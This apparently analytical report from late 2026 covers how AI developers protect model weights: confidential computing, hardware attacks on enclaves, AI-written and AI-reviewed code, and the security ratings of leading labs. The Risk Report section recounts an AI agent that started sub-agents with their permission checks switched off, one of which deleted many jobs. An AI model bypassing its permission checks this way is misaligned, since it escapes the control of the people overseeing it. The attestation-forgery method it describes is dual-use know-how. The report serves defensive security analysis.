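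This may be why most current work is on serving models. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to production on Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's. Training pipelines have received less attention, though they contain equally sensitive material, including checkpoints.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

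The best-documented large AI service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in June 2024. Apple's devices handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to PCC, which is meant to protect users' data even from Apple's own staff.

Apple promised to publish the software of every production version of PCC. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device sends data only to a server that attests to running one of the published versions. The device does the job that a key server would do for weights. Apple also left out the usual ways for staff to get into a running machine. PCC servers have no remote shell, the standard tool for typing commands on a distant computer, and no interactive debugging, according to an Apple passage quoted by Gruber (2024).

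Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide, a virtual environment in which anyone can study the software, and rewards for reporting flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits considered the design far better than many others. Its *PCC* (2024) also pointed out that Apple's promise to keep no user data can hold only if the system is used to answer requests, because training a model on the data would retain it.

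Apple built PCC around five requirements, which VentureBeat summarised. The last column of the table is a judgement of how much each would help a developer protect its weights.

| Requirement | Meaning for users' data | Use for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data for one request and keeps nothing | Little, because the weights have to stay |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the promises, without relying on outside components | Full |
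| No privileged access | Staff cannot bypass the protection, even during an emergency | Full |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one user without a broad attack that others would notice | Little, because one complete copy is enough |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check which software is running | Partial, since a developer could show its software to auditors without publishing it |

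PCC spreads users' data across many servers, so a thief who breaks into one gets only the few requests it is handling. The same design protects weights less well, because breaking into a group of machines that runs a frontier model gives the thief all of its weights.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* stresses that the company does not rely on confidential computing alone. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service, and entries cannot be secretly changed. Parts that could leak user data if compromised need attestations based on hardware from at least two vendors. A separate TEE that receives no outside input holds the keys. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over a preview period that summer.

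A developer could copy all of these measures to protect its weights. They take more work than switching on a processor feature, because engineers who can't log in to a broken server have to diagnose it from the limited logs they planned in advance.

### Three cheap attacks in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the encrypted memory that TEEs use. In each attack, the attacker inserts a small device called an interposer between the memory and the rest of the machine.

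| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Purdue, Georgia Tech and the firm Synkhronix |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer kind |
| Cost of device | Up to $1,000 | Under €50 | About $1,000 |
| What it defeats | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, NVIDIA's confidential mode |

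SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs. WireTap only observes the traffic between processor and memory, whereas Battering RAM interferes with it. According to Intel, Battering RAM could read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect. KU Leuven called the underlying problem a fundamental vulnerability in modern cloud hardware.

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on the kind of server that runs current models. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel and that the attack takes three minutes. Gaining control of the kernel is hard for an outsider, but a cloud company's administrators already have it, and they are the people a TEE is meant to keep out.

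The weights spend most of their time in the GPU's own memory, which is built into the same package as the processor and is much harder to tap. An attacker doesn't need to tap it, because TEE.fail can extract the secret keys that sign attestations. According to SecurityWeek, these keys can be used to run AI workloads without any TEE protection. A machine that fakes its attestation could request the decryption key from the developer's key server. Even a correctly working server would send the key, and the thief could then read the weights.

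The chip makers replied that they had never claimed their products could stop such attacks. Intel pointed out that WireTap and Battering RAM both require direct access to the hardware, and Keysight confirms that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Changing the encryption to hide repeated data or detect interference would take extra memory and time.

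That answer doesn't help a developer that fears a state, though it is reasonable for a bank that mainly fears remote hackers. RAND allows $10 million for an ordinary state operation, enough to buy the TEE.fail device ten thousand times over, and a bribed technician can provide the three minutes needed. Someone could also install the device before the server is delivered.

Apple's 2026 design is the clearest example of a company that uses the hardware addressing the weakness behind the three attacks, though Apple did not mention them. A forged Intel attestation would not be enough if a second vendor's chip must also attest to the machine, and a key server can refuse keys to any machine that is not on its list. Guards, cameras and seals would still have to stop a thief working on a listed machine, so protecting the weights requires both confidential computing and a guarded building.

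### A module that never releases the weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more drastic remedy, a secure weight module (SWM). This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the computing with them internally. It would accept requests and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. Banks already use hardware security modules in this way to hold cryptographic keys. Those modules are far simpler than a GPU, however, because signing a message takes very little computing.

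Even the best TEE depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system, no general-purpose instructions and no drivers that need access to the weights. The paper suggests keeping the weights in a permanently separate area that the device could write to only once. Fixed connections would carry no weight data from there to the area for inputs and outputs. A device this restricted might be simple enough for engineers to prove its main security properties. An administrator with full control of the surrounding server would have no more access than a customer.

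Nobody has built such a module. The paper describes several missing parts. One is a chip that can run large models, with a target slowdown of less than 10 percent. Another is a casing that can resist tampering by the most capable states, which existing tamper-resistance standards were not written to address. Leading firms estimate that this casing would take between 18 months and four years to develop. The complete module is "likely several years away from production readiness".

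The size and pace of AI create two practical difficulties. A two-terabyte model would not fit on one of today's chips, so its weights would be spread over a dozen or so, and the casing would have to enclose all of them or protect the links between them. Also, a chip that can do only what today's models need may not run next year's, just as Digital's VAX kernel ended up tied to an outdated computer.

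An SWM would also not prevent distillation, in which a customer trains a weaker imitation on the model's answers. The paper calls this an open problem. The proposed chip is for inference only, so it would not protect weights during training or let researchers study them directly. It suits finished models that are dangerous or valuable enough to justify special hardware, while a developer can switch on confidential computing now.

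### The cryptography underneath

All these designs depend on cryptography. The key server accepts an attestation because nobody should be able to forge the chip's signature. An attacker who found a mathematical way to forge it could impersonate a protected machine without touching one, so guarding the building would not help.

This became a more pressing concern on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current cryptography. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, quotes the agency as calling these findings and the prospect of quantum computers a significant threat. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure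 Security Agency said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems.

Two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Experts quoted in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. A US official told the Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, but would not say which companies had made the disclosures.

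There has been much speculation about what they found. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the NSA's guidance may be a reason to abandon certain 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, including P-256. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that this is his interpretation of indirect wording. Sen, in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, reports that the guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken or weakened. If Valsorda is right, it would matter for protecting weights in hardware, because Intel designed its TDX attestations around P-256 signatures.

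OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies backed the call to upgrade in a joint statement, which Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) described as rare. Software such as the key server is fairly easy to upgrade, but the NSA warned that upgrading may be difficult or impossible for firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys that attestation depends on. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that devices bought without quantum-resistant protections may need costly replacement.

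The advice is for sensitive government systems, but AI developers buy the same kinds of chips in very large numbers and keep them for years. The NSA also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. This matters less for weights than for diplomatic cables, because a model decrypted in 2035 will be badly out of date. Forged attestations would be worse, because they would let a thief get whatever model the machines were running that day.

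## Does AI that writes and checks code make these stacks safer?

AI models that can find weaknesses in cryptography can also search ordinary software for flaws, and they now write much of that software. Google said in April 2026 that agents generate 75 percent of its new code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. These figures are rough, since both companies sell coding tools and decided for themselves what to count. But a developer's security now depends heavily on how many flaws AI adds to the developer's code, how many it finds there, and how carefully people check the AI's work.

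### Flaws in AI-written code

Estimates of how often AI writes insecure code vary widely. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable flaws in more than 70 percent of the agent-written code that otherwise worked correctly. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45 percent of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found a known type of flaw in 12.1 percent of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub. The estimates probably differ partly because benchmarks concentrate on code where mistakes are dangerous, while many ordinary files do nothing an attacker could use. These figures don't show whether human engineers would have done better on the same tasks.

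In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy flaws already in a company's code. They chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. The researchers then ran the new code on an input known to trigger the original error.

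OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code 91 percent of the time when the surrounding examples were safe and 42 percent of the time when they weren't. Across five models, the average drop was 35 percentage points. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling agents not to copy bugs helped only partly. When the researchers asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw about 70 percent of the time, so a separate review step could catch many of these mistakes with little extra effort.

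Sun and colleagues chose places with similar code nearby, so 35 points is too high an estimate for everyday work. Still, the result gives companies another reason to clean up old code. In the earlier example of a company with a steady stock of 200 flaws, the stock would double if each flaw led agents to write one more every 40 weeks. A spy who could add a few insecure examples to a repository might also get agents to spread them, though the experiment did not test deliberate planting.

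### The strain on human review

The engineer who reviews each change is supposed to catch such flaws. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines what happened to review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 engineers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each engineer's output before and after adopting AI tools, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other trends.

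The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when active engineers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 before the order. The more cautious of the study's main estimates is that AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the amount of work.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with the early 2025 level as 100 | 100 | 310 |
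| Reviewers, with the early 2025 level as 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that for every 39 pull requests people commented on before, they later commented on about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to 99.

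The share of changes that engineers later undid did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures do not capture defects and incidents. DORA's measures have the same weakness. The study also covers only one company, which did not limit spending on AI tools and let its engineers choose when to adopt them.

Other data suggest the problem is wider. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, including on pull requests with no trace of AI. This may be because reviewers are paying less attention, but better code would also attract fewer comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of engineers,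 found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up.

AI is a poor substitute for a human reviewer when the danger is a disloyal engineer or a stolen account. An AI reviewer can read every change and can't be bribed, but an attacker with access to the same model can rewrite a malicious change until the model approves it, then submit it. Companies should decide in advance which changes may skip human review, according to He and colleagues. At an AI developer, changes to the build system, to access rules or to any program that handles weights should always get human review.

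### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI is already finding many software flaws. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by 22 May 2026 and confirmed about 91 percent, but the projects had fixed only 97. The reviewed flaws were probably not a random sample, so a smaller share of the remaining 21,000 may be real. The model was also bad at judging severity. Of the eight published flaws it had rated critical, only one kept that rating, partly because source code doesn't show how people have set up the software.

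*Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* (Techzine) reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix. An AI developer can order its staff to fix its own code, but it also depends on many of these maintainers.

AI is much less reliable at finding some kinds of flaw, such as logic bugs, which break a rule the program is supposed to follow, often without causing a crash. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when it reviewed the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 from the source code alone, but it may have memorized some of them during training. It found five of the nine bugs that no model had memorized.

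Anthropic separately found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre chips. The flaw could let a chip run unverified firmware. Such a flaw could undermine attestation, so AI review can help with hardware protections for weights as well as with ordinary software.

### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI is trying to automate the whole process from finding a flaw to confirming the repair. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, a system that grew out of a security sprint involving more than 250 people.

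| Step | What the AI agents do | Result OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Link each exposed system to its code and its owners | More than 100 service areas covered in the sprint |
| Discovery | Scan code, look for routes an attacker could take and add existing reports | No overall total |
| Validation | Remove duplicates and try to reproduce each flaw in a temporary copy of the system | 37% were duplicates; 19.5% reproduced; 0.81% false positives afterwards |
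| Ownership | Send each flaw to the team responsible | 90.6% of assignments accepted |
| Verified repair | Write and test a fix, then test again after people have reviewed and installed it | 0.53% of fixes rolled back |

An agent validates findings because there are too few people to check them. It starts the affected service in isolation, tries the attack and keeps the evidence, so an engineer receives a working demonstration instead of an unconfirmed report. Checking that fixes have been deployed also matters, because OpenAI discovered that some fixes its engineers had merged were not yet running on all its machines.

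These figures come from OpenAI, which doesn't say how many findings the percentages are based on. OpenAI also closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Teams began on urgent issues before the inventory was complete, so this good result may be due more to the earlier lack of attention to those issues than to the new system. The findings outside the 19.5 percent were not necessarily wrong, because some tests could not run properly. A strict validation test can also reject real flaws that are hard to reproduce, even if it produces very few false positives. The low rollback rate shows that fixes rarely caused trouble, but some may still have introduced new flaws.

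Above all, none of the figures measures how many flaws remain. OpenAI could estimate this by planting known flaws and counting how many its agents find, or by running two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, including 20 that the first also found. The second search found a fifth of the first one's flaws, so its 80 are probably about a fifth of all flaws, which puts the total at about 400. Together the searches found 160, leaving about 240. If both use the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws and the true number will be higher. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* suggests measuring coverage, delays, repairs, cost and the quality of findings, but not estimating how many flaws the agents missed.

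Agents also can't test a system that is missing from the inventory, and a company could easily overlook one like the forum through which Hacktron got in. The factory is also a new target, since a spy who broke into it could find confirmed flaws that OpenAI had not yet fixed, with instructions for reproducing them.

AI can also find code that outsiders can reach unnecessarily, so that developers can block access to it without first finding its flaws. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic had Claude search 25 projects for such code. In OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, outsiders could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off. The project's fix put about 20 percent of the code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in, which helps protect against every flaw in that code, including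 any that a state has kept secret.

### Rewriting Bun in Rust

Rewriting old software in a memory-safe language such as Rust used to cost too much. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI changed this for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and that Claude Code depends on. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. Using an early version of Claude Fable 5, he had a Rust version after 11 days. Willison puts the cost at about $165,000 at normal prices, or 31 cents per original line.

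One Claude instance translated each file, and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The Rust version then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. These tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

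Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the change to a widely used product is good evidence that the rewrite worked. It is weaker evidence about security. The first version closely follows the old design and still contains "unsafe" sections that the team plans to reduce, and about a fifth of Bun was in C++ rather than Zig. Reviewers caught one mistake that would have freed the same memory twice. The Rust compiler had accepted it because the code passed memory to an outside library. Tests of normal behaviour may also miss what an attacker would try.

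An AI developer could use the same method on the C and C++ libraries beneath its serving software if it has good tests for them. It could use the method on a chip maker's firmware only if it had the source code and could install the result.

### Proofs written by AI

Proof seems even better suited to AI, because nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, since a small program called a proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. Kan and Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, which proved all 318 theorems in the reglang library. Earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight.

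In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem applied AI to existing software on a larger scale. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs cover the compiled program and run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the proof of seL4. Claude also repaired flaws it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected software. If that works reliably, it would remove one of the main obstacles to using proofs at a company that changes its code constantly.

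These proofs guarantee much less than the one for seL4. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer or give a file to the wrong person. The proofs also apply only to programs that run a single thread on RISC-V processors, in a simulated Linux environment. AI developers mostly use other processors and run many threads at once.

A proof also can't show that its specification is right. Suppose a developer proves that its key server gives the decryption key only to machines on an approved list. The proof remains valid even if any engineer can add a machine to the list, because the specification doesn't cover who may change it. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how an application should behave before AI can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen in use. In Anthropic's project, Claude wrote the specifications too,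 by converting existing tests. If AI writes both the specification and the proof, a person who understands the system still has to read the specification.

The checker can also be wrong. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug that briefly let the widely used checker Lean accept a false proof in the summer of 2026. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

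AI therefore makes proofs less work to write, but does little to reduce the work of deciding what to prove. This favours small programs with clearly defined functions, such as one that protects the key to the weights. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise recommends starting with widely used software of under 200,000 lines, which it considers a lower-risk but still expensive investment. Anthropic's test on logic bugs showed that writing down the rules is useful even without a proof.

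### Do defenders have a head start?

OpenAI argues that defenders have two advantages for now. They can give AI agents direct access to their own source code, and they can use the newest models before attackers get anything as good. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking. He also thinks AI may favour defenders in the long run by making secure code and proofs much cheaper to produce.

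Access to source code gives developers an advantage over attackers only for private software, because attackers can also read the code of Linux, vLLM and the thousands of public libraries in a developer's stack. A spy who copies a private repository, as Hacktron's researchers probably could have done, can also search it for flaws for as long as they like.

A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. But the lead helps only if defenders install fixes in time. For example, if a company has 200 flaws, adds no new ones and fixes 5 percent of the remainder each week, it still has 103 after three months. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of finding and using each one would have a 64 percent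 chance of succeeding with at least one. If AI raises the weekly repair rate to 20 percent, only 11 flaws remain and the attacker's chance falls to about 10 percent. The gain would be smaller if the attacker also had a better model, because he would be more likely to find each remaining flaw.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's model turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000. Any machine that gets the fix a week later is exposed in the meantime.

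The defenders' lead threatens states less than it threatens ordinary criminals. States may already have stockpiles of zero-days, although defenders who use AI to repair software at scale will fix some of those flaws. Techzine reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with help from Mythos Preview. States can also try to get the newest models through false accounts or front companies. Developers restrict the most dangerous abilities to approved users, but Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to break into OpenAI.

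The defenders' head start depends on keeping the weights secret. A state that stole a developer's newest model could use it, as the defenders do, to search for flaws, including flaws in the developer's own systems.

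## How well defended are the leading developers now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. A system at SL3 should stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees. If the report is right, neither company can count on keeping its weights from a foreign intelligence service that seriously wants them.

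### The December 2026 ratings

There is little public evidence for the ratings. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes one named expert, Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it would take to withstand a country like China.

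"Just below SL3" could describe quite different companies, since a company with 250 of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would be below the level, as would one with 150. Gupta takes the reviews to mean that the companies can deter criminals but perhaps not states. That may be generous, because a company short of SL3 may also have gaps that a well-funded gang or an employee could exploit.

The reported ratings are slightly better than some forecasters had expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its fictional leading developer at SL2 in early 2026. This was guesswork, so the comparison mainly shows that informed people did not expect much more than SL3 by now.

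Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required companies and governments to keep working together. It had already conceded the main point in August. For OpenAI, the best evidence supporting the reported rating is the July incident, in which its own agents read hundreds of stored secrets before anyone stopped them. OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights, though, so the incident is consistent with the rating but does not confirm it.

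### What Anthropic promised and what it left out

Anthropic has published more about its security than its competitors have, so its gaps are easier to see. In May 2025 it introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it designed to stop activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic" insiders, and state-sponsored groups that attack many targets indiscriminately. Anthropic did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, or state hackers who single out the company.

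Despite the similar names, ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, because SL3 also covers threats from staff with access to the weights. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard without meeting RAND's.

Anthropic had widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. One danger ASL-3 addressed was that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this requires many people to get an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly changed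 the risk. The other danger was that AI systems doing research would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable only if a thief keeps the model to himself. If he publishes it, as somebody did with Meta's model in 2023, anyone can get a copy and remove its safeguards. The small number of capable employees is reassuring only if the company knows who they are. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider depended on access to systems that process the weights, and critics asked whether this also excluded the staff of cloud companies whose machines run its models.

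ASL-3 brought substantial changes besides two-person approval for access to the weights. Company devices run only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews, and Claude helps review routine changes so that engineers lose little time. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, which it describes as a step towards perhaps one day keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related matters, just within the 5 to 10 percent it had planned.

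In the same document, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Almost every company has such exceptions, because some old system or urgent project can't follow the new rule. An attacker needs only one that leads to the weights, and Anthropic did not publish how many there were.

### The February 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy behind these standards. Earlier versions committed the company to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company dropped that commitment but did not lower any of its existing protections.

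Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" as a recommendation for the whole industry, not as part of the company's own plans. The recommendation covers models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to obtain new biological or chemical weapons, and models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans for the research-automating models include "moonshot" security projects and an effort to log and analyse all important AI development work, partly to detect insider threats.

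Anthropic argues that if it stopped and other developers didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some force when applied to theft. If two companies have equally capable models and a state can easily steal one, protecting the other much better does little to keep those capabilities from the state. The argument fails when one company is clearly ahead, because a thief who wants the most capable model can then get it only by stealing that company's weights.

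The policy makes an exception if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risks, and will delay development until it has that argument. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors with such models have strong protections. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some are careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, usually with incomplete information about its competitors.

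Developers can also change the thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of automated research for the second time that year. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on a danger their definitions miss, and credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sensible release decisions so far. But he would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because they will always be able to find reasons why it shouldn't.

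### The August 2026 admission

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, includes an appendix on the security of its model weights. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic still doesn't claim to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. This is strong evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own defences well, but weaker evidence about other companies, whose systems it can't inspect.

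The appendix also gives reasons to expect the problem to get harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from different suppliers, some with less mature security than others. Attackers benefit from better AI sooner than defences improve. And as developers make it harder for customers to misuse a model or copy its abilities from its answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

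Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. It attached caveats to six of them but redacted the text, and rud.is points out that readers can't tell which six. A caveat might concern a few machines that will soon be replaced or the servers that hold the newest model.

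In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but found out only through an outside tip. The contractors did not get any weights.

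In the other incident, an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. Agents quietly copying files would have left no such obvious sign, although other controls might have caught the transfer. According to rud.is, Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring of AI use still misses some employees and some work on sensitive clusters.

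### What the other developers have published

OpenAI's security requirements are in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs security controls that include layered defences, narrow access rights and regular checks by outside auditors. For the next category, "Critical", OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate controls. The framework describes the kinds of measures OpenAI will take but doesn't tie them to one of RAND's levels, so an outsider can't compare them directly with the December rating.

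Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. These recommendations do not show how secure Google is today, and the Financial Times report did not rate Google either. Google has unusually strong controls on what its servers may run, but an employee copied confidential files for a year without being caught.

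In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Almost any level of security could satisfy that wording. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed that its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

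| Developer | Stated aim | Attackers covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 now; SL4 as an industry recommendation | Criminals, corporate spies, basic insiders | Audits, certifications and penetration tests |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" standards | Set through a list of controls, not a RAND level | Regular third-party audits |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Those of the matching RAND level | None promised for weight security |
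| Meta | Protection where feasible and practicable | Hackers and thieves in general | None promised for weight security |
| xAI | Enough security to prevent theft | Motivated non-state attackers | None promised for weight security |

In these documents, only Google DeepMind and Anthropic say when a developer should be able to resist an ordinary state operation, and neither unconditionally promises to reach that level of security. Google DeepMind notes that strict security helps less if other developers don't adopt it. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

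Chinese developers are harder to compare. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that mention infrastructure security only in general terms. Several of them publish the weights of their best models. A company like Moonshot has to protect such a model from theft only until its release. It must still protect its unpublished research and prevent anyone from altering the files its users download.

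### What outsiders can check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a December study by the research organisation SaferAI, scored what twelve companies promise in their frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was in things that at least one AI company already does.

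The companies scored lowest on having people who could say no to a decision. The median company scored zero on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many companies promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risks against one another's, as some do, they could all lower their standards without breaking any promises.

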